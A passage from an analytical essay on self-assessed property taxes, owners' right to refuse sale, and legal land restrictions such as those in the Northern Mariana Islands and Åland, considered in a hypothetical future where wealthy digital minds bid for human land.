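New power lines and cheaper rockets would help, but growing demand could use up the benefit. If digital demand doubled every two years, it would take a little over thirteen years to fill empty land with room for a hundred times the capacity in use at the start. Digital minds could run short of land on Earth well before space became cheap to reach.

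Digital minds would probably buy some farmland before most homes. The United States uses about 12 million hectares to grow corn for ethanol. Solar panels on all of it would generate roughly 13,000 terawatt-hours a year, about three times the country's current electricity use. Digital minds could grow a great deal without taking land that produces food or houses people, but humans own the ethanol land too. The third premise is strong for farms and houses near good power supplies. It applies to human land in general only if digital demand outgrows the remote sites on Earth while outer space remains expensive.

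### Why the land might not come back

The LessWrong commenter holds a view close to the fourth premise, but about a land value tax. The argument is most persuasive in the case of a farmer whose fields lie beside a power line. At a tax of 2.5 percent, she would have to pay at least $87,500 an acre every year to deter a bidder willing to pay $3.5 million an acre, while ordinary cropland rents for $160. Owners who face lower bids may be able to keep their land.

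The land that sold for $6.3 million an acre illustrates the fifth premise. Inman (2026) reports that the seller put together the 97 acres for about $57 million, mostly in 2021, and sold them for $615 million in 2025. If the earlier owners had kept their $57 million in cash, they could have bought back about nine acres at the 2025 price. Some of the increase may have come from the seller's work combining the plots and preparing the site. NAHB writes that land sold at such prices "does not come back to the housing market".

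Under a self-assessed tax, however, the new owners would also have to declare a price, and any human who paid it could force them to sell. Weyl and Zhang's model relies on property changing hands in this way. The sixth premise is that this would stop once digital minds owned the land, because they would declare what it was worth to them and hardly any human could pay that much.

How much land humans keep in the long run depends largely on whether any of it returns to them. If 2 percent of human land passed to digital minds each year and none returned, humans would lose half of it in 34 years and 87 percent in a century. A slower rate of loss would delay the loss of nearly all human land but not prevent it. If 0.5 percent of digital minds' land also returned to humans each year, the human share would never fall below a fifth.

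None of these authors fully defends the sixth premise, but Salib and Goldstein come close. They expect AIs to have a reason to trade with humans for resources, "but only until the resources were reallocated". After that, humans would need something else to sell, and Salib and Goldstein suggest labor. An AI that could do every job better than a human might still hire one, because its own time would be worth more on other work. They think this could continue long after AIs had overtaken humans. The wages would give people an income, but people could buy land back only if that income grew faster than digital bids. Payments from the tax revenue could also help, depending on who received a share.

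### Theft, heavy taxation and ordinary sale

The owner consents less fully to a forced sale than to an ordinary one, because the law requires her to declare a price. But unlike a thief, the buyer pays her that price, and the law protects the money she receives.

The LessWrong commenter feared taxes so high that humans could not afford to stay where they lived. A self-assessed tax could push people out even at a low rate. Marta may be able to pay her $10,000 bill, but she loses the house because the land is worth far more to somebody else than the price she declared.

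She may even do worse than under a heavy land value tax. If an official had taxed her on land worth $4 million to digital bidders, she might have had to sell, but she could have taken the highest bid. The tax would have lowered the bids, though perhaps not to $400,000. When she is forced to sell at her declared price, the buyer keeps the difference between that price and the $4 million the land is worth to him. The public recovers some of it later through the tax he pays.

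In an ordinary sale, the owner can hold out for part of that difference, as the homeowners in Ashburn could when a developer offered them $4.4 million an acre. She can also refuse to sell. GlobeSt's *Some Farmers Are Rejecting Massive Data Center Buyouts* (2026) describes a landowner named Huddleston who told the men who wanted her farm, "You don't have enough to buy me out." Other farmers refused even when developers invited them to name their price. Under a self-assessed tax, Huddleston would have had to name a figure, and the men could have bought the farm by paying it.

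## The case for keeping the owner's right to refuse

Huddleston could turn the men away because American law lets a landowner refuse any private buyer. More than 99 percent of private land in the United States is held in fee simple, meaning full ownership with no end date. These owners decide whether to sell, to whom and at what price, and can leave the same right to their heirs.

*In Defense of the Fee Simple* (Wyman 2017) defends this arrangement against the self-assessed tax and against a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell, who suggested that some buyers might take land on weaker terms. A developer might keep an option to buy back a whole block after ten or twenty years if, say, property values there had fallen. Or people might own a claim to some plot in a district, and have to move to an equivalent one when the district was rebuilt.

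Wyman replies that critics of the owner's right to refuse must show three things: that much land is in the wrong hands, that this right is the cause, and that their replacement would do more good than harm. She finds little evidence for any of them. Zoning also keeps land from builders, and may do so more than stubborn owners do. Buyers can often get around holdouts, too. The Pennsylvania Railroad assembled the site of its New York station, which held 500 buildings, through agents who did not know who they were buying for. Official opinion about the best use of land can also change quickly. In the twentieth century, American planners cleared whole neighborhoods to put the land to better use, and many people soon considered the projects a mistake.

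She also doubts that the most valuable sales need to be forced, because a buyer and seller with a lot to gain will usually agree on a price. This argument matters more as bidders get richer. If Marta would leave for $400,000 and a digital bidder would pay $4 million, any price in between leaves both better off. They may haggle for months, but neither has much reason to give up a deal worth $3.6 million between them. Forcing the sale of a single plot would therefore mostly change who gets the $3.6 million, though this does not hold where a project needs many adjoining plots.

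### Things that are worth more together

Fennell thinks holdout is a serious problem, but she does not think the self-assessed tax can solve it. In *Property Attachments* (2019), she argues that the tax goes wrong because many things are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart, like a left and a right shoe.

Suppose a farmer owns a pasture and the well that waters it. Together they are worth $500,000 to her. The pasture alone is worth $150,000 and the well alone $20,000. If she prices them separately and declares $20,000 for the well, a buyer can take it and leave her $330,000 worse off, with a dry pasture and $20,000 in cash. To be safe, she must declare $350,000 for the well and $480,000 for the pasture. She then pays tax on $830,000 for a farm worth $500,000.

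Posner and Weyl would let the farmer register the two as one lot at $500,000, which solves her problem. Fennell accepts that this works for things with a single owner, but it doesn't work for things with different owners.

Her example is a row of five houses whose owners are close friends. Each house is worth $400,000 to its owner while the others stay, but only $100,000 if he is the last one left. A developer buys four of them for $1.6 million. The fifth owner loses $300,000 and receives no compensation. If the site was worth $1.75 million to the developer, the five owners and the developer are together $150,000 worse off, even though every sale took place at the declared price. The fifth owner could not have registered his house and his friends' houses as a single lot. Declaring a higher price would not have helped him, because the developer did not want his house.

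Fennell suggests giving the remaining owner the right to make the developer buy his house as well, or requiring developers to buy either all the houses in such a group or none. This developer would have given up if the only choice had been to buy all five for $2 million. But someone would have to decide which houses belong together, and owners could no longer simply price their own property.

A similar difficulty arises when a home's value depends on how long the owner can stay. Fennell imagines Alice, whose new home would be worth several times more to her if she could stay the thirteen years until her five-year-old finishes high school. If she declares a price that reflects the full stay and somebody buys the house halfway through, she has paid years of extra tax for stability she didn't get. Fennell perhaps makes this sound worse than it is, because the buyer also has to pay Alice the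 high price. But no declared price guarantees her the thirteen years, whereas an ordinary thirteen-year lease would. The reserved period that Posner and Weyl describe would cover two years at most.

Tyler Cowen, an economist, extends the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* If he owns eighty things that together make up a plan of life, the value of each depends on whether he will keep the others. He can price the things as one lot, but the lot won't include the skills and plans that make them useful to him. The farmer has the same problem if she has spent twenty years learning how her pasture drains. She could declare a higher price to cover the value of that knowledge, but Cowen expects cautious people to declare too much and pay too much tax.

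In a review for the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, David Henderson calculates the tax on his own house, where he had lived for 32 years. At a rate of 7 percent and a market price of $900,000, he would owe $63,000 a year. He would probably declare $1 million to be safe, which would raise the tax to $70,000.

Posner and Weyl would answer that the tax would bring house prices down. If the market price fell to $300,000, Henderson would owe $21,000 on it. But the extra $100,000 he would declare because he likes living there might not fall with the market, and he would still owe $7,000 a year on it. He would also have lost $600,000 of his wealth when the law changed.

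### What people would accept to leave

A person can require far more money to leave her home than she would pay to buy it. A family that could borrow only $300,000 to buy its own house might still refuse to move for less than $500,000. This is rational, because income limits what the family can pay but not what it would accept. Under the self-assessed tax, an owner who wants full compensation in a forced sale has to declare the higher figure and then pay tax on it from that same limited income. Cowen objects that the tax makes keeping a home depend on what the owner can pay.

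Nadler and Diamond (2008), in *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights*, asked 568 Americans to imagine that they owned a house worth $200,000. The county wanted the site and offered them a very similar house nearby and all their moving expenses. If they refused, the county could take the house and pay them only $200,000. Just 19 percent accepted without asking for more. About 36 percent wanted at least another $100,000, and 9 percent said that no sum would be enough.

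In a second experiment with 313 people, a private developer made the offer and nobody mentioned a forced sale. This time 56 percent wanted at least $100,000 extra, and 15 percent would not sell at any price. That share was 23 percent among people who imagined that the land had been in the family for a hundred years, and 7 percent among those who imagined two years.

No money changed hands, so some people may have overstated how much they would want. They also seem to have had no firm figure in mind. In the first experiment, those who chose from a list of sums asked for an average of $67,000 extra, compared with $32,000 for those who wrote in their own figure. These problems suggest that the gap is smaller than the headline results imply, but also that many owners would find it hard to declare an accurate price.

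Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. *Pinning Down Subjective Valuations* uses survey data on happiness to estimate that owners value their homes at around 22 percent or more above the market price. Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, argues that the market price already includes more of this personal value than most scholars think. Even so, 22 percent of the price of a $400,000 house is $88,000, and an owner taxed at 2.5 percent would pay an extra $2,200 a year to declare it.

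### Who would pay for staying put

A reader told Hanson that the tax would move money from rooted people to mobile ones, and was right about the direction. Suppose two neighbors own identical houses that either could replace for $300,000. One would leave for that sum, but the other wants $400,000. If each declares the price they would accept, a 2.5 percent tax costs them $7,500 and $10,000 a year. If they share the revenue equally, the rooted neighbor pays the mobile one a net $1,250 a year.

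Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, measured how much attachment differs from person to person. They gave Americans descriptions of other places to live and asked how likely they would be to move to each. From the answers, they estimated how much each person valued not having to move, apart from the expense. The average was about a year's income, but it was 34 percent of a year's income for people who called themselves mobile and 230 percent for those who called themselves rooted. Even for a move within ten minutes' walk, the figure was 62 percent of a year's income. The median was $31,000, and nearly a quarter of people had values above $100,000.

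The reader also guessed that rooted people are a majority and are worse off. The evidence is mixed. Pro Builder reports a survey in which 47 percent called themselves rooted and another 15 percent felt stuck where they were. The rooted tended to be older, married and homeowners, which does not suggest poverty. Those who felt stuck had less education and worse health. Nextgov's *Why Some Americans Won't Move, Even for a Higher Salary* (2019) reports earlier estimates that put the cost of moving at 270 percent of income for people over fifty and 57 percent for younger people. The tax would therefore burden older people most, whether or not they were poor.

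Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that the tax be refunded among similar owners. A grandmother would then pay more than she got back only if she valued her home more than other grandmothers valued theirs. This would stop the tax from moving money from old to young, but the owners most attached to their homes in each group would still be paying the others in it.

Hanson's comparison between owners who want stability and polluters depends on who already had a right to what. A polluter spoils air the neighbors were already breathing, whereas a bidder loses nothing he had when Marta refuses to sell. Followers of Henry George would say that nobody made the land, so the bidder has as good a claim to the site as she does. That is a reasonable argument for charging her for the site, but a poor one for charging her for the garden or for thirty years of living there.

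### Freedom from other people's plans

Wyman thinks the right to refuse is worth keeping even if the tax would make land use more efficient. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if he never uses it. If any stranger can buy Marta's house at any time, she can't be sure where her children will go to school. She has to watch what developers are doing and adjust her price. She also has less reason to help run the parents' association or clean up the local park.

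Posner and Weyl could reply that holdouts now have power over developers, and that the tax would only reverse this. Wyman answers that the exchange would be even only if people were as likely to be developers as holdouts. Most people own a home or hope to, and few will ever have the money to assemble a building site. Digital bidders would make the exchange even more one-sided, because Marta would have no use for her new right to buy their server halls at the declared price.

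Wyman finds the same concern for independence on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where nineteenth-century tenants farmed land owned largely by absentee landlords. One farmer told a commission in 1875, "People will make sacrifices to get clear of the hateful name of paying rent." The island's government ended the system that year by forcing the remaining landlords to sell. So compulsory purchase has sometimes helped people with little money become independent owners. It did so there because the government was acting for the tenants and the landlords were richer.

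### What a right to refuse cannot stop

Against very rich bidders, the right to refuse protects owners who would not sell at any price, but there may be few of them. In Nadler and Diamond's second experiment, 85 percent of people named a price, and the highest they could choose was $1 million plus the replacement house. A bidder who would pay $4 million for Marta's plot could afford that. If 15 percent of owners refused a first offer and 23 percent of their heirs refused a second, the same families would still own only three or four homes in a hundred. The 23 percent is the refusal rate among people whose families had held the land for a century.

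Sellers would at least get a much better price than under a forced sale. A family with $1 million can move and live well, as long as digital bidders have not made everywhere else expensive too. Tenants would get neither the money nor the choice, because the right to refuse belongs to their landlord.

Owners who refused to sell could still face higher costs as others sold. They would pay more for food if servers and solar panels replaced farms, and more for electricity if data centers bid for it. Many would also pay more in ordinary property tax. If an official assessed Marta's house at the $4 million that bidders would pay, a 1 percent tax would cost her $40,000 a year unless the law limited the increase. She might then have to sell because she couldn't pay the tax, even if she had refused every offer.

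A buyer can also purchase everything around a holdout. Fennell points out that developers already buy out some neighbors early to make a street less attractive to the rest. The last of the five friends would lose his $300,000 under ordinary ownership too. He and his friends could agree not to sell, which would be much harder if each could be forced to sell at any moment. But the other four would have to keep the promise when somebody offered them several times what their houses were worth.

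The right to refuse does not bind the government either. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed New London, Connecticut, to take people's homes for a private redevelopment that was supposed to revive the city's economy. According to Wyman, the redevelopment never happened. A city that hoped for tax revenue from server halls could use the same power.

The right to refuse would also pass to the buyers. Once a digital mind owned Marta's plot in fee simple, it could turn down every human offer for as long as it existed. A digital owner need not die, so the plot might never come back on the market the way human-owned land does when its owners die and their heirs want the money.

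## The case for keeping the tax with protections for human holders

Because the forced sale would give humans at least some chance of getting land back from digital owners, a middle position is to keep it but change its terms so that human holders are harder to buy out. Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme like this for a world with digital minds. Hanson, who supports the tax, has proposed several of the parts, and people who like the tax less have proposed others.

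### A second chance for the owner

Hanson's simplest protection is for an owner who has set her price too low. In *Fine Grain Futarchy Zoning Via Harberger Taxes*, he would let her take the property back after a forced purchase if she acts quickly and pays 1 percent of the buyer's new declared price. She would presumably also return what the buyer paid. Unless she then raises her price, someone else can buy the property the following week.

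Suppose Marta would not leave for less than $400,000, but she hasn't looked at the register for years and her declared price is still $300,000. A buyer at that price might be a person who values the house at $390,000, or a digital mind that wants the plot for a server hall.

| | Human buyer | Digital buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's new declared price | $390,000 | $4 million |
| Marta's fee to get the house back | $3,900 | $40,000 |
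| Price she must then declare to keep it | $400,000 | More than $4 million |
| Her yearly tax at 2.5 percent | $10,000 | More than $100,000 |

The right works very well against the human buyer. Marta pays $3,900, plus another $2,500 a year in tax, to keep a house she would otherwise have lost for $100,000 less than it was worth to her. Against the digital buyer, she can correct her mistake but can't pay the tax on the corrected price. If she declares $400,000 instead, another bidder can buy the house the next day, and ten rounds of this would cost her $400,000 in fees.

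A rich buyer could also declare a price so high that Marta can't afford the fee. If it declares $40 million for the week in which she may act, it owes about $19,000 in tax, while her fee is $400,000. It can lower its price after that week. *Highlight*, a post on the Ethereum Research forum, quotes a wording of Hanson's rule that would prevent this by setting the fee at 1 percent of the old owner's declared price. Marta would then pay $3,000 whatever the buyer declared.

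Hanson later decided that the 1 percent rule was hardly needed, because the buyer has to declare a new price immediately and the old owner can buy the property back at that price before handing it over. He also expects speculators to keep owners from underpricing by much. But the buyback right would protect Marta far less than the 1 percent rule would. To get back the house she had just sold for $300,000, she would have to pay $390,000 to a human buyer or $4 million to a digital one.

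The 1 percent rule does little harm to efficiency when one house is sold, since it delays the sale by only a few days. It does more harm when a builder buys twenty adjoining plots, because each former owner could take hers back and demand a huge price for it. Hanson therefore added in October 2021 that former owners should not have this right when somebody buys a whole block. A digital bidder might then avoid the rule by also buying the house next door.

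### Refusing an offer and paying more tax

A stronger protection lets the owner refuse to sell if she raises her declared price to match the offer and pays back tax. The back tax is the extra she would have owed if she had declared the higher price all along. Without it, every owner would declare a low price and wait for a challenge, and bidders would stop looking for underpriced property because they could never get it. If Marta refuses $450,000 after declaring $400,000 for three years, she owes $3,750 in back tax and her yearly bill rises by $1,250.

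Refusing $4 million would cost her $270,000 in back tax and $100,000 every year after that. The back tax is also harder to justify here, because digital minds may have started bidding only last week. It would be fairer to charge it from the date bids first reached that level.

Some critics think the right to refuse would fail even against ordinary investors. In *Mobile Home Parks, Harberger Auctions, and The Hold-Up Problem*, Greg (2025) imagines a 7 percent tax on land alone. He owns a plot that he declares at $10,000, with an $80,000 house on it that he can't move. An investor offers $20,000 for the plot and would get the house too. To refuse, Greg must pay tax on the offer, which is $1,400 a year instead of $700, and he says he couldn't afford it. His example is weaker than he suggests, because most owners would pay an extra $700 a year to save an $80,000 house. But the investor could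 profitably offer almost $90,000, which would raise the tax for refusing to about $6,300 a year.

Refusals might help Marta more as a way of bargaining. She could turn down $400,000, then $1 million, and sell at $2 million if she thought the bidder would go no higher. Three years of back tax on the difference would come to $120,000, much less than the extra $1.6 million. She would still leave her home, but with far more money. The drawback is that the holdout problem would return, because every owner on a building site could bargain in the same way.

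*Highlight* goes further and lets the owner decide when to sell. Bidders deposit the full amount they offer, the tax is based on the highest bid, and the owner may accept that bid whenever she likes. She loses the property against her will only if she stops paying the tax. The deposit prevents anyone from raising Marta's tax with a bid they couldn't pay, though an enemy with enough spare cash could still raise it.

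The post also suggests limiting how fast the tax can rise, perhaps to one doubling a week. At that speed, Marta's bill would go from $10,000 to $100,000 a year in less than a month. If it could double only once every ten years, the same rise would take 33 years, and many owners could live out their lives at home. But slower increases would also lead to more holdout. The post concedes that owners could again demand high prices from anyone who needed a whole strip of land, and recommends the scheme for things buyers seldom want in bulk, such as internet names.

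### Exempt homes, low rates and shared refunds

A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested exempting primary residences, which would let Marta refuse to sell again without paying for that right. Weyl and Zhang found smaller gains from taxing homes than from taxing business assets, so the exemption would remove a part of the tax that their model supports less strongly. But it would also let one homeowner stop a buyer from assembling a site that needs twenty plots, and it wouldn't protect tenants unless it also covered rented homes.

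Exempting homes would also do little for farmers, whose fields digital bidders would probably want before most houses. A farmer could keep an exempt home and lose the fields around it to solar panels. An exemption for a fixed area per person would cover some farmland too. A thousand square meters for each of eight billion people is just over 5 percent of the world's land, and that much good Iowa land can grow enough corn to meet the calorie needs of five people. The allowance could therefore be generous without reserving most of the planet. But people who own no land would gain nothing from it unless they also received land, and it would protect only 0.05 percent of a farmer's 200 hectares.

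A milder protection, which Posner and Weyl already propose, is a low tax rate on things that are seldom sold. But a rate tied to turnover would protect human owners poorly if digital minds began buying houses. If they raised turnover from 5 to 40 percent, a tax set at half the turnover rate would rise from 2.5 to 20 percent, and Marta would owe $80,000 a year on a declared price of $400,000. To avoid this, the government would have to base the rate on sales between humans and keep it fixed.

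At a fixed rate of 0.25 percent, Marta could declare a value of $4 million and still pay $10,000 a year, as she does now. But a digital mind that bought a house could declare the same value and pay the same tax, and few humans could pay $4 million to buy it back. A low rate for everyone therefore slows the loss of human land but makes that loss harder to reverse. A lower rate for humans only would avoid this, but it would give digital minds a reason to hold land in human names.

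Hanson proposes refunding the tax within pools of similar owners. He worries that a community might agree to declare low prices and shun anyone who buys at them, as stamp collectors might do with their stamps. He therefore wants the pools to be small, because neighbors who share a pool would gain little from such a pact, since their refunds would fall by as much as their taxes.

The same arithmetic would let them declare very high prices. Suppose a hundred owners like Marta share a pool and all declare $4 million. Each pays $100,000 and gets $100,000 back, so they prevent forced sales below that price at no net cost. If only Marta raises her price, she pays $90,000 more but her refund rises by only $900. The plan works only if nearly everyone joins and the government subtracts the refund before sending the bill. It would also put the houses out of reach of ordinary human buyers, so the tax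 would no longer prevent holdouts among humans. And if the pools sorted owners by wealth, as Hanson suggests, rich digital minds would get their own tax back.

### Limits on the buyer or on the tax itself

A limit on how much land one buyer may take would stop a single rich bidder from emptying a town, but it would also block some purchases that supporters of the tax want. In *Fix Zoning Via Self-Set Tax Package Buys*, Hanson welcomes the idea of an investor buying a whole area, removing wasteful building restrictions and selling most of the houses back to their former owners.

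Digital minds could easily get round a limit on each buyer by copying themselves. If each buyer may own one house, a thousand copies of a digital mind can buy a thousand houses. The law could count copies as one buyer, but officials would have to trace where each mind came from and decide how different two copies must become before they count separately. A simpler rule would limit how much land all digital buyers together may buy. A yearly limit alone would only delay the loss of human-held land, so lasting protection would also need a cap on the total share of land that digital minds may own.

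Greg would confine the tax to assets such as radio spectrum, intellectual property and orbital slots. Governments could add mineral rights and newly opened land. If they applied the tax to deserts and seabed sites before anyone settled there, digital minds would bid mostly against one another, and neither Marta nor the farmer would face a forced purchase. Society would lose any benefits of applying the tax to existing factories and city land, and humans who depended on income from oil or gas rights would still be exposed to forced sale. All other land would stay under ordinary ownership, so digital minds could still make offers that few owners would refuse.

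### Reserving land for local people

Another way to protect human holders is to restrict who may buy, as many countries already do. The Scottish Land Commission (2018) found that 18 of the countries it studied had some form of approval for landowners, and 12 countries required approval for foreign purchases.

The Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands (CNMI), a United States territory in the western Pacific, goes much further. Article XII of its constitution lets only people of Northern Marianas descent own land or hold long leases on it. People qualify if they have at least one-quarter ancestry from the islands' Chamorro or Carolinian peoples, and some adopted children also qualify. Outsiders could lease land for up to forty years, including renewals, until a 1985 amendment raised the limit to fifty-five. Any sale or lease that breaks the rule is void from the start.

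In 1978 a company agreed to lease a plot there for thirty years, with the right to renew for twenty more. It had paid rent for almost seven years and built on the land, but an owner of the land sued, and in *Wabol v. Villacrusis* (1992) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Article XII and voided the whole lease. The judges called the restriction paternalistic but accepted its purpose of stopping inexperienced islanders from selling the basis of their family life to much richer outsiders for a short-term gain.

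That reasoning would apply equally to digital bidders, but the legal ground was narrow. Only fundamental rights apply automatically in such a territory, and the court decided that equal access to land was not one of them. An American state could not rely on this exception, so its courts would have to decide whether the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers digital minds.

Outsiders soon found ways to use local people as titleholders. In *Aldan-Pierce v. Mafnas*, a CNMI Supreme Court case, two lawyers without local ancestry arranged to pay for a plot while one lawyer's secretary held the title. She would lease it to them for the longest term the law allowed, at very low rent.

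The CNMI Supreme Court's *Ferreira v. Borja* gives some idea of what such a lease was worth. An outside couple paid about $100,000 for three plots, and a local partner, Diana Ferreira, took the title. In 1988 a company bought the couple's interests for $1.1 million, and Ferreira agreed to lease it the land for 55 years. The same day, she agreed to sell her title for $60,000, about an eighteenth of what the company had paid the couple. This is only one deal, made while the parties were in court over who owned the land, but discounting future rent gives a similar result. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 55 years of rent are worth 93 percent as much as rent forever. Digital minds would lose little by leasing, and at a thousand times human speed they would have 55,000 years of thinking time before the lease ran out.

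The sisters who had sold the plots argued that the sale was void, and the islands' Supreme Court first agreed, reasoning that the couple had become the real owners because they had paid. In *Ferreira v. Borja* (1993), the Ninth Circuit called it "incongruous" to create an ownership right for someone and then treat that right as a violation. The islands' court gave Ferreira the full title in its 1995 ruling and left the outsiders with none. Using a nominee has since been risky for whoever supplies the money. A digital mind that paid a human to buy land could lose it if the human decided to keep it, whereas a lease of the permitted length carries no such risk.

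No published study appears to measure how much Article XII lowers land prices. Vui-Talitu reports in *Northern Marianas alienation of land restrictions under review* that the head of the Saipan Chamber of Commerce expected land values to rise if the islands relaxed Article XII. Landowner Vince Seman said that few local people had the money to buy, while many sellers had only one plot and needed cash for school or medical bills. The restriction thus keeps land in local hands partly by leaving owners with fewer buyers. Dela Cruz (2009), a former justice of the islands' Supreme Court, blames the rule in *The Article 12 experience in the past 25 years* for a decade of lawsuits and for making investors reluctant to return. He also objects that judges can only void a deal that violates it, however harsh the result. Residents without local ancestry may also vote on changing the rule, under a Ninth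 Circuit decision described in the Saipan Tribune's *9th Circuit Affirms Manglona's Ruling*.

The ancestry test can also divide families. In *In re Estate of Imamura*, the court held that heirs without enough local ancestry could not inherit family land. A rule that reserved land for biological humans would similarly prevent an emulation of Marta's brain from inheriting Marta's house.

Long leases would cause more trouble under the self-assessed tax than they do in the Marianas, where local owners decide whether to sell. Suppose only humans could make forced purchases, but they could lease the land to anyone. A human investor could buy Marta's house for $400,000 and lease the plot to a digital mind for 55 years. If the digital mind valued the land at $4 million, the lease would be worth about $3.7 million. The investor would not be acting as a nominee, since he would be using his own money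 for his own profit. Human bids would rise toward the digital price, and Marta would be hardly any safer. A ban on digital buyers therefore also needs strict limits on leases and any other deal that gives digital minds use of the land.

### A stricter model in Åland

The Åland Islands, a self-governing, Swedish-speaking province of Finland, have such a limit. People need a right of domicile, a kind of local citizenship, to own or occupy land there freely. Many are born with it. Newcomers can apply after five years' residence if they are Finnish citizens, according to Nordic Co-operation's *Housing in Åland*. They must also know Swedish, and they lose the right if they live outside Åland for more than five years, according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*.

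Åland's current act, *Landskapslag om jordförvärvsrätt och jordförvärvstillstånd* (Ålands författningssamling, 2024), lets tenants rent the same property for up to five years without a permit, compared with 55 years in the Marianas. A newcomer who plans to stay can get a permit for a house plot of less than 4,000 square meters, but usually not on the shore. The government decides case by case whether other outsiders may buy or lease. If Marta lived under such a rule, an investor could offer a digital tenant only five years on her plot, too short for a server hall built to run for fifteen.

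Companies are harder to control, because outsiders can buy a company instead of its land. Under the act, a company that has been based in Åland for five years can get a permit if at least two-thirds of its board members have the right of domicile or have lived in Åland for five years. The directors must have a real connection with the company. The Government of Åland (2019) defended the two-thirds rule, arguing that a weaker one would undermine the purpose of the law. The government can also restrict sales of a company's shares. In a 2020 case, a company argued that such a restriction violated its owners' property rights (Government of Åland, 2020).

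The act also requires officials to refuse buyers who act for someone else or use an artificial arrangement to avoid the law. In 2025, mainland Finland passed a ban on property purchases by buyers from countries that wage wars of aggression, and The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the ban includes a permit requirement to prevent purchases through dummy buyers. Officials can use such rules against a human who secretly buys for a digital mind. The rules are less useful against a company with real local directors who follow an AI's advice on every decision, since the act's test depends on who sits on the board.

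No published study appears to isolate the effect of Åland's rules on land prices. Such rules could reduce Marta's tax as well as protect her house, because she would have to deter only buyers who could use the land themselves or rent it out for short periods. If those buyers would pay no more than $450,000, she could stay by declaring a little more than that. But the efficiency cost could reach $3.6 million on her plot alone, less whatever the builders would gain by going elsewhere.

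Åland also has a forced sale that favors local people. In 1921 the League of Nations provided that when someone from outside buys land there, a resident or the local authorities may buy it from them. If the two sides disagree, a court sets the price with regard to current prices. RURALIZATION's *D6.3 Quantitative analysis of land holdings and land market trends* says this is still the law. A similar right would let humans recover land from a digital owner without paying its declared price. But if digital bidders had already raised prices throughout the district, a court that followed current prices would set Marta's price at the same $4 million.

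## What price a human owner could afford to declare

Rich bidders can raise both the chance that a human owner has to sell and the price she gets. A small model with one owner and one possible buyer a year shows when she gains from this and when she loses.

Nora would leave her house for $300,000, which is her reservation value, v. She declares a price p and owes tax on it at a rate t. The chance that somebody buys the house within the year is q(p), which falls as she raises p. In the model of Weyl and Zhang, the owner pays the tax before the buyer decides, so she owes it whether or not she sells. She therefore chooses the price that makes this sum as large as possible:

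q(p) × p + (1 − q(p)) × v − t × p

The three terms are the money from a sale, the house if nobody buys it, and the tax. If Nora raises her price by a dollar, she gains q dollars on average from buyers who would still buy, and she pays t dollars more in tax. She also puts off a few buyers, each of whom would have paid her p − v more than the house is worth to her. At the best price, the gain equals the two costs:

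p − v = (q − t) / (−q′)

Here −q′ is the drop in the chance of a sale for each dollar Nora adds to the price. She asks for more than her reservation value whenever q is larger than t, as Marta did with a turnover rate of 7 percent and a tax of 2.5 percent.

She asks for much more when bidders are rich, because an extra $10,000 deters so few of them. Suppose the tax is 5 percent, and the year's only buyer is equally likely to value the house at anything from zero to a maximum, B. By the formula, her best price is then halfway between $300,000 and 95 percent of B. The last column of the table gives what she has on average at the end of the year, after tax, counting an unsold house as $300,000.

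| Highest bid (B) | Tax she can pay | Declared price | Tax due | Chance of purchase | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | Any amount | $435,000 | $21,750 | 28% | $315,000 |
| $600,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | 33% | $313,000 |
| $6 million | Any amount | $3 million | $150,000 | 50% | $1.5 million |
| $6 million | $20,000 | $400,000 | $20,000 | 93% | $373,000 |

If Nora can pay any tax bill, she gains from having richer bidders. She declares a price of $3 million and has a 50% chance of selling at that price.

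The one-year model probably understates the price she would declare, because an owner who keeps the house may still sell it later. If the house is worth $15,000 a year to her, she discounts future money at 5 percent a year, and she expects equally rich buyers every year, she does best to declare about $4.4 million. More bidders would also raise the price. If ten of the richer buyers came in a single year, she would declare about $4.7 million and still have a 91 percent chance of selling.

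### What a limited income does

The most an owner can declare is her yearly budget divided by the tax rate. At a tax of 5 percent, a budget of $20,000 a year supports a declared price of up to $400,000. That budget is fairly generous for a $300,000 house, since Posner and Weyl cite typical housing payments of about 6 percent of a home's value, which would be $18,000. Every extra $1,000 of yearly income, including any dividend from the tax, would let Nora add $20,000 to her price.

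The limit costs her only about $2,000 on average against the poorer bidders, but against the richer ones it costs her more than $1.1 million and makes it almost certain that she has to move.

She is still better off than before the richer bidders came, because $400,000 is $100,000 more than the lowest price she would accept. On these assumptions, digital minds would buy out nearly every owner like Nora within a year or two and leave them all better off. People who fear dispossession therefore have to show that one of the assumptions is wrong.

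The most fragile assumption is that Nora can pay the $15,000 annual tax on her own reservation value. If she had only $10,000 a year, she could declare no more than $200,000, and every sale would cost her $100,000. Her average result would then fall from $223,000 with the poorer bidders to $193,000 with the richer ones. Owners strongly attached to their homes face the same problem at much higher incomes. Someone who would leave only for $1 million needs $50,000 a year for the tax before richer bidders stop being a threat to her.

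An owner who never wants to sell has to declare the full $6 million and pay $300,000 a year, fifteen times Nora's budget. This figure ignores the tax's effect on bids, which would fall because a buyer has to pay the tax too. *Optimal Taxation of Assets* (Tideman and Mecherikunnel, 2021) shows that an asset with a steady income is worth that income divided by the sum of the tax rate and the discount rate. Suppose Nora's plot would earn a digital bidder $300,000 a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. The bidder would pay $6 million for it with no tax, but only $3 million with a 5 percent tax. Nora could then prevent a forced sale by paying $150,000 a year.

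| Tax rate | Highest bid | Yearly tax to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $5.7 million | $14,000 |
| 2.5% | $4 million | $100,000 |
| 5% | $3 million | $150,000 |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |

The annual bill never exceeds $300,000, which is what the bidder would earn from the land in a year, no matter how high the tax rate is. So complete security would cost a large share of the rent that a digital tenant would pay for the same plot. Tideman and Mecherikunnel want the public to collect nearly all of that rent from landowners. They suggest a land tax of around 5 percent a month, which would take ten-elevenths of the rent at an interest rate of 6 percent a year. Under such a tax, people could live on valuable land only if they could pay almost as much for it as the most productive user.

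### Selling well without being able to stay

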